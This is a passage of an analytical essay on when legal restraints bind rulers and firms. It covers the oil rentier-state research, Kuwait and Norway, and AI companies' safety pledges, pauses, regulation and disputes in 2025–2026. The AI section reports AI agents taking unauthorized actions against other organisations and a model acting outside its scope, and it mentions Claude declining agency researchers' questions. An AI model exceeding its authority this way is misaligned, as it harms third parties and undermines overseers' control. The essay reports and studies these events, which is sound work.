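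Several governments reminded the Council in 2022 that Russia was not the only permanent member to have used force abroad. Mexico recalled invasions by the United States and France and the loss of much of its territory. Kenya blamed the 2011 intervention in Libya for spreading terror to neighbouring countries. Both still voted for the draft resolution against Russia. Russia's ambassador replied that Washington had carried out too many invasions to lecture anyone, but this did not defend the attack on Ukraine.

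The United States has since used force in Venezuela and Iran. It and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, four days after the United States abstained on the Assembly's call for a ceasefire in Ukraine. These operations differ from Russia's attempt to annex its neighbour's land, but the Charter's ban covers much more than annexation, and the United States can use its veto to block enforcement, as Russia can. The war with Iran interrupted the American-led talks on Ukraine for eight months.

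## Oil states, where revenue does not come from people's work

Russia can pay large bonuses to new soldiers partly because it sells oil and gas abroad. A government with enough oil could pay its soldiers, police and officials without taxing anyone's work. Oil states are therefore the closest existing test of how rulers treat people whose work brings in little of the state's revenue.

Oil earns a *rent*, which is income beyond the cost of production. If a barrel costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. A few thousand workers can produce a great deal of rent. Michael Ross notes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that in a rentier state, the government receives this rent directly and only a few people help to produce it. Farm exports seldom fit this pattern, because they need many workers and most of the money goes to private growers.

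The few workers an oil state needs can still have great power over it. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which deprived the shah of the money that paid for his army. But when employees of Venezuela's state oil company went on strike in December 2002 to force out President Hugo Chávez, he dismissed about 18,000 of them, nearly half the staff. Much of the production returned within months, and he stayed in office.

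### Three ways oil could keep a ruler in power

A ruler who needs taxes has to ask people for money, and they can ask for a say in government in return. Historians have traced the demand for representation in early modern England and France to kings' attempts to raise taxes. A ruler with oil can avoid taxing people, so they have less reason to ask what he does with the oil money. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that this argument applied to the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

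The ruler can also use the money to buy support with government jobs, cheap fuel or free housing. He may fund business associations and clubs that could otherwise organise against him, so that they depend on him. Scholars disagree about how deliberate this is. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments set out to destroy independent civic institutions in the 1970s, while Ruth First found no consistent policy in Libya against an independent business class.

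Finally, governments can use oil money to pay for force. Their citizens may want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but these governments can afford to stop them. The Republic of Congo used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. In practice rulers combine these methods. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits, including 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry.

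### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP and scored democracy from 0 to 10. He then tested how well reliance on oil predicted the democracy score five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. Countries as reliant on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not, as one would expect if it matters how many people earn the income.

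The damage was greater in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovers oil and starts exporting $10 billion of it a year. Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points after five years if the average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Ross tested the three mechanisms by adding a measure of each to his model and checking how much oil's effect shrank. It shrank by 17% when he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes such as those on income and sales, by 7% when he added government spending, and by 6% when he added military spending. These results are consistent with all three mechanisms but leave most of the effect unexplained. The tax result weakened when he allowed two or three years for taxes to act, and the military result was only marginally significant.

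A more basic problem was that the Arabian Peninsula has both a great deal of oil and a long history of monarchy. When Ross allowed for the region separately, oil's effect shrank by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. It was no longer significant in a stricter test, reported in a footnote, that compared each country only with its own past.

### Two centuries of data

Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so comparing it with Sweden cannot show what oil did to it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that unmeasured differences like this had misled earlier researchers. They collected data going back to 1800 and followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More resource income went with less democracy in eight of these countries and with more democracy in 19, while the other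 26 had no clear pattern. A statistical test comparing each of 163 countries with its own past linked oil to slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries lacked a control group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries became much more so.

They also thought that most of the two centuries provided little evidence about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the rent. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, it should have had little effect until they received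 it.

Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross calculated the chance that a country would become democratic in a given year.

| Years | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 | More than $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without much oil has about a 53% chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years. The chance is 27% with more than $100 of oil per person and 14% with more than $500.

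The difference also appeared in comparisons of countries with their own past, but its size depended on the year the change was assumed to have begun. Assuming a 1980 start, a large rise in oil income, of about $2,600 per person a year, lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. Assuming a 1984 start, the drop was 4.7 points. Even then, oil explained only about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries.

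Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove that state takeovers caused the change. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) proposes the end of the Cold War as the cause instead, and argues that researchers have neglected the influence of the major powers. Georgia, which has almost no oil, held new elections after mass protests against a rigged vote in 2003. That same autumn, Ilham Aliyev succeeded his father as president of neighbouring Azerbaijan, which has plenty of oil. Neither explanation fits the timing exactly, because oil countries began to fall behind in the early 1980s, after the takeovers peaked between 1973 and 1976 but before the Cold War ended.

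### Later studies

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that researchers had published hundreds of studies on the politics of resource wealth since 2001. Ahmadov combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), to assess the dispute over oil and democracy. He found that oil went with less democracy across the world, by more than a trivial amount, but that the relationship varied a good deal between regions and political systems. Latin America is the clearest exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

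Some researchers still find no general effect of oil on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and several statistical methods, and found no lasting effect of oil income that held up across them. Treisman (2010), in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, argued that fears that oil condemned Russia to authoritarian rule were exaggerated. Russia has since become far more authoritarian, but that alone does not show that oil was the reason.

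Newer research examines what happens when oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Governments can seldom predict the exact year of the peak, so a political change at that point is less likely to have an earlier cause. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher than the trend among oil producers would predict. The gain was about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980.

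The steps in between mostly fit the theory. Over the decade after the peak, government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP, pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive. Repression did not rise with the protests, and after ten years it fell. The gains look smaller when countries that peaked after 1980 are compared with countries without oil. The oil countries had been falling behind before the peak, and afterwards they mainly stopped falling further behind. Some other event could also have coincided with the peaks, although Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely.

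Together, the studies make it fairly likely that oil money has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but they leave it much less clear how.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway and Kuwait both have a lot of oil and small populations, and both have saved enormous sums, but they differ in almost everything that determines who controls the money. The figures here are approximate and are from the early to mid-2020s.

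| | Norway | Kuwait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government revenue | The oil fund covers about a quarter of the budget, and taxes cover most of the rest | Oil provides about 90% |
| Tax on wages | Yes | None |
| Citizens with public jobs | About 30% of those in work | About 80% of those in work |
| Foreign workers | Can vote in local elections after three years and later apply for citizenship | Need an employer as sponsor, cannot vote and very rarely become citizens |
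| Who can remove the government | The elected parliament | The emir |

When drillers found Norway's first large oil field in 1969, its governments had answered to an elected parliament since 1884, and women had voted since 1913. The country already had a tax office, strong unions and parties that could argue about the money. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves the state's oil income in a fund worth about 20 trillion kroner, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Under a 2001 guideline, since tightened, governments should spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3% a year. Parliament could drop the guideline at any time, but the fund publishes its holdings, so voters and rival parties can see what a government takes out. Kuwaiti law, by contrast, forbids officials to disclose details of the country's fund.

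Kuwait's ruling family, the Al Sabah, once depended on merchants for its income. Around 1910 several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler had to persuade them to return. In 1938, the year drillers found oil, the merchants forced a later ruler to accept an elected council. He dissolved it six months later, after it tried to take control of the oil company's payments. Once oil exports began in 1946, the family no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants.

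Yet Kuwaitis kept more political power than the theory predicts. From 1963 they elected a National Assembly that could question ministers and vote them out, although the emir chose the prime minister and twice shut the Assembly for years. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family needed Kuwaitis' support, so it met opposition leaders in Saudi Arabia and promised to restore the constitution. It held elections in 1992. In May 2024 a new emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Over the following year the government revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

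Most workers in Kuwait are foreigners, who make up about 70% of its nearly 5 million residents and do almost all the private-sector work. Kuwait depends on their labour, but it can replace any of them. Before the Iraqi invasion, about 400,000 Palestinians lived there, including many teachers and engineers. Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq, and after the war Kuwait forced out most of the Palestinians who had stayed and recruited workers from other countries. When thousands of Bangladeshi cleaners went on strike over their pay in 2008, the government deported hundreds of them, but the strike also led it to set a minimum wage for cleaners.

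### Why Kuwait's rulers pay their citizens

Kuwaiti citizens receive free schooling and health care, cheap housing loans and a good chance of a government job. In early 2011 the emir also gave each of them 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. These benefits show that rulers can have reasons to look after people other than needing the revenue from their work.

Kuwait's rulers are generous to their citizens partly because they can easily afford to be. Oil revenue of $50 billion a year is about $33,000 for each of Kuwait's 1.5 million citizens. In Nigeria, with more than 220 million people, the same sum would be less than $230 each. But a small population does not make a ruler generous. Equatorial Guinea has fewer than 2 million people, and oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa by GDP per person, yet a 2006 survey classed about three quarters of its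 people as poor. President Teodoro Obiang, who took power in 1979, kept the money within a small circle.

Kuwait's rulers had stronger reasons to share. The merchants had organised against them, and from the 1950s the government bought the merchants' land at inflated prices, which made them rich and gave them less reason to seek power. Citizens can also revolt, and the 2011 gift came just as protesters were toppling the president of Tunisia. Permanent jobs are a more believable promise than a single payment, because withdrawing the jobs would anger thousands of families at once. Sharing may also help protect Kuwait from its much larger neighbours. In 1990 Iraq failed to persuade any prominent Kuwaiti opponent of the Al Sabah to join a puppet government, and a population with no stake in the state might have been less loyal. Kinship and religious duty may matter too, but it is hard to tell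 how much.

Kuwait's citizens have lived well for more than 70 years while contributing little of the state's income. Migrants, whose work the state needs every day, get much less. So a person's share depends less on how useful their work is than on whether they could cause the ruler trouble and whether the ruler counts them as a member of the country. Kuwait's example gives some reason to doubt that rulers will neglect people whose work they do not need, as people now also fear they will because of AI.

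But the ruler largely decides who counts as a citizen, and some people have lost their citizenship. Kuwaitis won their position partly by bargaining when the rulers needed their money or loyalty. In Equatorial Guinea, people had much less bargaining power and received little of the oil money. Kuwait therefore shows that a ruler can have good reasons to be generous without needing people's work, but not that those reasons will last.

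### Countries that were already democratic

There is little evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Ross saw no harm to democracy from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. Andersen and Ross cite several studies that found oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimated that countries' largest finds left their level of democracy 8% lower on average than it would otherwise have been, but found no significant change in India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic.

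Venezuela shows the risk of relying too much on averages. From 1958 it held competitive elections while relying largely on oil revenue, which its two main parties shared out. After 1999 Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, took control of the courts and the electoral authority. High oil prices helped Chávez pay for popular social programmes while he did so. Venezuela had also relied on oil during four decades of democracy, so oil alone cannot explain democracy's collapse, but it made the collapse easier to finance.

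Most of the democracies that found oil and stayed democratic also kept taxing their people's work. Norway still raises most of its budget that way, so we can't learn from it how a democracy would fare if it no longer needed those taxes. Timor-Leste is a closer test because its petroleum fund pays for most of the government's spending. It has held free elections since it became independent in 2002, which is encouraging, but it is one small country with a little over 20 years of independence.

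## AI companies and governments in 2025 and 2026

Oil lets a government earn a lot from the work of a few people. The companies that build the most capable AI models hope to sell AI that does work people now do, and they have begun to use AI for much of their own research. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, paused some of their work in 2026 over safety problems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that neither stopped altogether. Each had reason to worry about what its rivals would do during a pause.

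### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for models that might become dangerous. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put such safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain that promise.

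Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

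Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both pause or both continue, each gets 50. If only one pauses, it gets 20 and its rival gets 80. A serious accident would cost each company 60. The probability of an accident is 10% if both pause, 30% if only one continues and 50% if both continue. The table gives the expected result for the company choosing between the two rows.

| | The other company pauses | The other company continues |
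| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 44 | 2 |
| Continue | 62 | 20 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue and expect 20, although each could expect 44 if both paused. In Gans-Morse's model, Russian firms could give up force once enough of them expected the others to sue. A change in expectations would not help here, because a company certain that its rival will pause still gains by continuing. The figures leave out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

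The result depends on how much a company loses by pausing alone. If it would still get 45 of the 100, pausing would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that being careful often hurts a company less than people assume, because it attracts staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and a practice that impresses recruits may hurt a company far less than a long pause would.

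Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that federal politicians had little interest in AI safety, and that the strongest protections might be impossible without help from national security agencies (Anthropic (2026)). These are good reasons to rewrite the policy, but they only weakly support dropping the pause, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, or cannot protect it from thieves, arguably has more reason to stop.

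Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had its own commitment problem. It made the promise in 2023, when keeping it required little sacrifice, and withdrew it as the sacrifice drew nearer. Anthropic instead promised to set public goals and grade itself on them, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promised to meet stricter standards whenever it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. That last promise could in principle get two companies out of the trap in the example, but only if each can check what the other is doing.

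### Pauses after agents exceeded their authority

Both companies paused within months anyway. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things they weren't authorised to do and affected other organisations. Google did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

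| Company and month | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its newest models | An unreleased model acted outside its scope | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model acted outside its scope | 11 days |
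| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next main model | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026) reports OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days.

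The pauses diverted staff from other work. Axios reported that during its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before it could go back. For the November delay, it was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, away from building models (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). But smaller experiments continued during the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), and Amodei described his company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

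The November delay is the most interesting case because Anthropic acted alone and, by its own account, was not responding to an incident. It had listed its shares only 11 days earlier. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, which does not fit the idea that investors punish any company that slows down. But unconfirmed rumours of a research breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the same weekend. The delay was also only six weeks, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

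Amodei had changed his mind about the speed of AI development only that summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had started to do much of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July. He still thinks a complete halt is impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

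So far each company has decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. Both promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, which would let others check such decisions. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have received less access than promised, because the companies also want to protect trade secrets. Two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

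### Which rules bind the companies

Amodei concluded in November that only a law could make every company comply. Some laws already exist, though most of them are new.

| Restraint | Is it binding? | Largest penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes, and the EU has had power to fine since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |
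| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet possible |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | The FTC can demand documents and sue | Depends on the case | Investigation open, no known charges |
| White House accord | No | None | Not possible |

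The European rules are the strongest. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The European Commission can now demand information, test a model and, if necessary, order its withdrawal from the European market. It has not fined any developers, but it has had these powers for only four months, so this does not yet show that it is reluctant to use them.

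The two state laws mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them and report serious incidents. The fines are small for a big company. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. California's law may do more by forbidding developers to punish employees who report grave dangers. In the soldier's calculation, this lowers R, the punishment for refusing.

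A developer can also limit what such a law requires of it by choosing what to put in its plan. Anthropic keeps its compliance document for these laws separate from its voluntary policy, which probably makes it easier to change the policy without breaking the law. Mowshowitz accuses the company of writing one document for the law and another "for real". An Illinois law, also in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. It affects firms that use AI to hire and manage people more than firms that build it.

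An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it. The accord could still be the kind of public signal Weingast described, since staff, customers and journalists can now see when a company breaks its commitments, though they would have to decide for themselves whether to act.

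### Election money on both sides

Congress could replace the state laws with weaker federal ones, which gave the companies a reason to spend on the November 2026 elections. The political group Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light federal regulation. But Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and Amodei, favours stricter rules.

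| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, overstate Leading the Future's effectiveness because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Contested races are better evidence. In a New York primary in June, the group spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million to support him. In November, a Republican senator, Darline Graham, lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, despite more than $4 million from industry groups. Her race was the industry's largest bet of the general election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*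 (2026).

In both of these races, the side with more AI money lost. Candidates who had written AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in Congress with help from Public First. But two thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and Democrats did well almost everywhere, so these candidates might have won without the money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that the AI groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that the groups largely stopped backing candidates directly in the general election.

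Voters seem to have restrained the industry more in these contests than they restrained the billionaires who defeated California's wealth tax. One reason may be that opponents of the tax far outspent its supporters, whereas AI companies funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Much of the money for stricter rules therefore came from a company that would have to follow them and may expect them to burden its rivals more.

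### A supplier refuses the Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic refused an order from the US Defense Department. Anthropic and three other companies had each signed a contract with the department in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his officials to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

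The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The label also lets the department bar its contractors from using Claude in their department work.

Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, where they would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates their fundamental rights (Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The government answered that a model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. The government had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a planned operation as a breach of its terms, according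 to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The government has some good reasons for its position. Voters can remove a president but not the managers of a software company, and a commander needs to know that his equipment will work. But the department could have addressed those concerns by cancelling the contract and buying from someone else. The label went further and threatened Anthropic's business with other firms. Even if the government promises to stay within the law, it is the first to judge what the law allows, and the disputes over deportations and tariffs show how long a court can take to correct it.

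Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law required only a reasonable concern about risk, not hostile intent by the supplier. It considered manipulation a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice.

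The department needs only one valid designation, so it can still exclude Claude. Anthropic asked the court on 15 October to reconsider, warning that companies could face punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former security officials supported the request. Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, which they took as a sign that he had decided first and found reasons later (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The challenge was still pending in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

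Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses it objected to, but did little to stop the government from pursuing them with other models. By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic was in much the same position as the New York prosecutors who would not drop the charges against Eric Adams, because others were available to do what it would not. Anthropic did get some benefit from the dispute, since public use of Claude rose sharply. But other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and the former officials fear that these suppliers will write fewer limits into their contracts.

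### Staff who could leave

The strongest example of staff power in the industry predates 2025. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board gave in and reinstated Altman after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

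The threat worked because OpenAI could not have developed its models without those people. Signing was also unusually safe because of Microsoft's offer, and each new signature made the next one safer. Many employees held shares in OpenAI that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed, so they had a financial reason to sign as well as their loyalty to Altman.

But the staff used their power to defeat a formal restraint. The board controlled OpenAI through a non-profit, and its duty was to humanity, not investors. Employees who refuse to cooperate limit whoever they oppose, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff opposed the board rather than the chief executive it was supposed to supervise.

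Staff have since tried to slow the companies down, with less visible results. AI employees signed another letter in July 2026, but the companies that paused training over the following weeks said they did so because of incidents with their agents. KTVU reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of researchers' concerns, which is better evidence of influence. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during 2026. One former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days later, but it is unclear from Amodei's account whether the departures influenced him.

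A company can usually replace a single researcher who resigns over safety. Only a large group leaving together could stop the work, and whether they could depends on how much of the work still needs people.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as of August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. The percentage is also not a good measure of how important Claude's work was, since the rest may include deciding what to study and whether to trust the results. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had a reason to publish an impressive number, although Amodei was using the same trend to argue for slowing down.

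Even if the figure is roughly right, a mass walkout in August 2026 would have stopped most of Anthropic's research, including much of what Claude led, because nobody would have been there to supervise it. But the share had risen from almost nothing in six months. Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

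## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers could still have stopped most of the company's work by leaving, much as a few dozen officers in Seoul helped stop martial law by stalling. In other cases, people refused and it made little difference, or a court won without anyone refusing. The table compares the seven cases, with separate rows for South Korea and Iran, and for Russian businesses and Chiquita.

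| Actor | Harm sought or done | Formal restraint | Whose cooperation the actor needed | Outcome | Delay before a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's president | Shutting parliament by force | Parliament's power to end martial law | Army officers and police | Failed within six hours | 4 months to removal, 14 to a life sentence, now under appeal |
| Iran's leaders | Killing thousands of protesters | A constitutional right to assemble | Security forces chosen for loyalty | Protests subsided, government survived | None so far |
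| US president | Unlawful tariffs and detentions | Court orders | Officials and government lawyers | Emergency tariffs ended, mass detention continued | No conviction over the El Salvador flights after 20 months |
| Russian businesses, 1990s | Extortion and murder | Criminal law, commercial courts | Gunmen, who were easy to replace | Most firms had given up force by 2010 | Often none |
| Chiquita | Paying a group that killed civilians | US and Colombian law | Its managers | Payments lasted seven years | From the last payment, 3 years to a fine and 21 to prison sentences |
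| Multinationals and low-tax countries | Shifting profits away from other countries | Global minimum tax | Governments willing to leave profits untaxed | Tax survives, with an exemption for US groups | Short, since the tax applies to each year's profits |
| Russia's government | Invading Ukraine | UN Charter | Soldiers and trading partners | War continues | Sanctions within days, no trial after nearly five years |
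| Kuwait's emir | Suspending parliament, revoking citizenship | Constitution | Foreign workers, who are easy to replace | Assembly dissolved in 2024 | None so far |
| AI companies | Agents intruding on other organisations | EU and US state laws, mostly new | Researchers | Short pauses | No known fine so far |

### Orders that someone could refuse

Formal restraints seem to work best when carrying out an order depends on someone who can refuse it. South Korea is the clearest example, and Iran fits too, because soldiers there had far more to fear from refusing. The American tariff ruling is evidence against this idea, because the Supreme Court stopped the tariffs even though customs officers had collected them for a year. The minimum tax doesn't depend on refusal either, because governments collect it for their own gain.

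Refusal can also fail or undermine legal oversight. The Defense Department replaced Anthropic with other suppliers, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving against the board that was meant to supervise the company.

The cases better support the narrower claim that a legal limit usually stops force only when the actor depends on people who can refuse and can't be replaced in time. When the harm is mostly money, a court can order repayment later, so refusal matters less. But someone still has to carry out the ruling. In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes rejected the administration's policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official insisted that her ruling was not binding, and the administration kept denying detainees a chance of release, the Los Angeles Times reported.

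### Inside states and between them

The invasion of Ukraine suggests that limits work better inside states, which have courts and police, than between them, but there are counterexamples. The constitutions of Iran and Kuwait did little to restrain their rulers, and dozens of governments have adopted the minimum tax although no world government could force them to.

Inside a state, the police can enforce a ruling against a citizen or a company, but they might not enforce one against the person who commands them. Russian courts could settle a dispute over an unpaid invoice but could not protect Yukos from the Kremlin. A ruler facing his own courts is therefore in much the same position as a state facing other states. He obeys a rule only if he would lose the help of people he needs by breaking it.

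That was true of Yoon but apparently not of Iran's leaders, or of Putin when most governments condemned his invasion.

### Violence and influence

The law seems to stop rich people from using violence better than it stops them from shaping the rules. Murders of businesspeople in and around Moscow fell by about 85% between 1997 and 2005. Opponents of California's billionaire tax legally outspent its supporters by about 11 to one. But Chiquita paid gunmen for years, and Prigozhin still had an army in 2023.

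Money also failed to buy influence in some cases. The side with more AI money lost in New York and South Carolina, and Khodorkovsky went to prison after funding Russian opposition parties.

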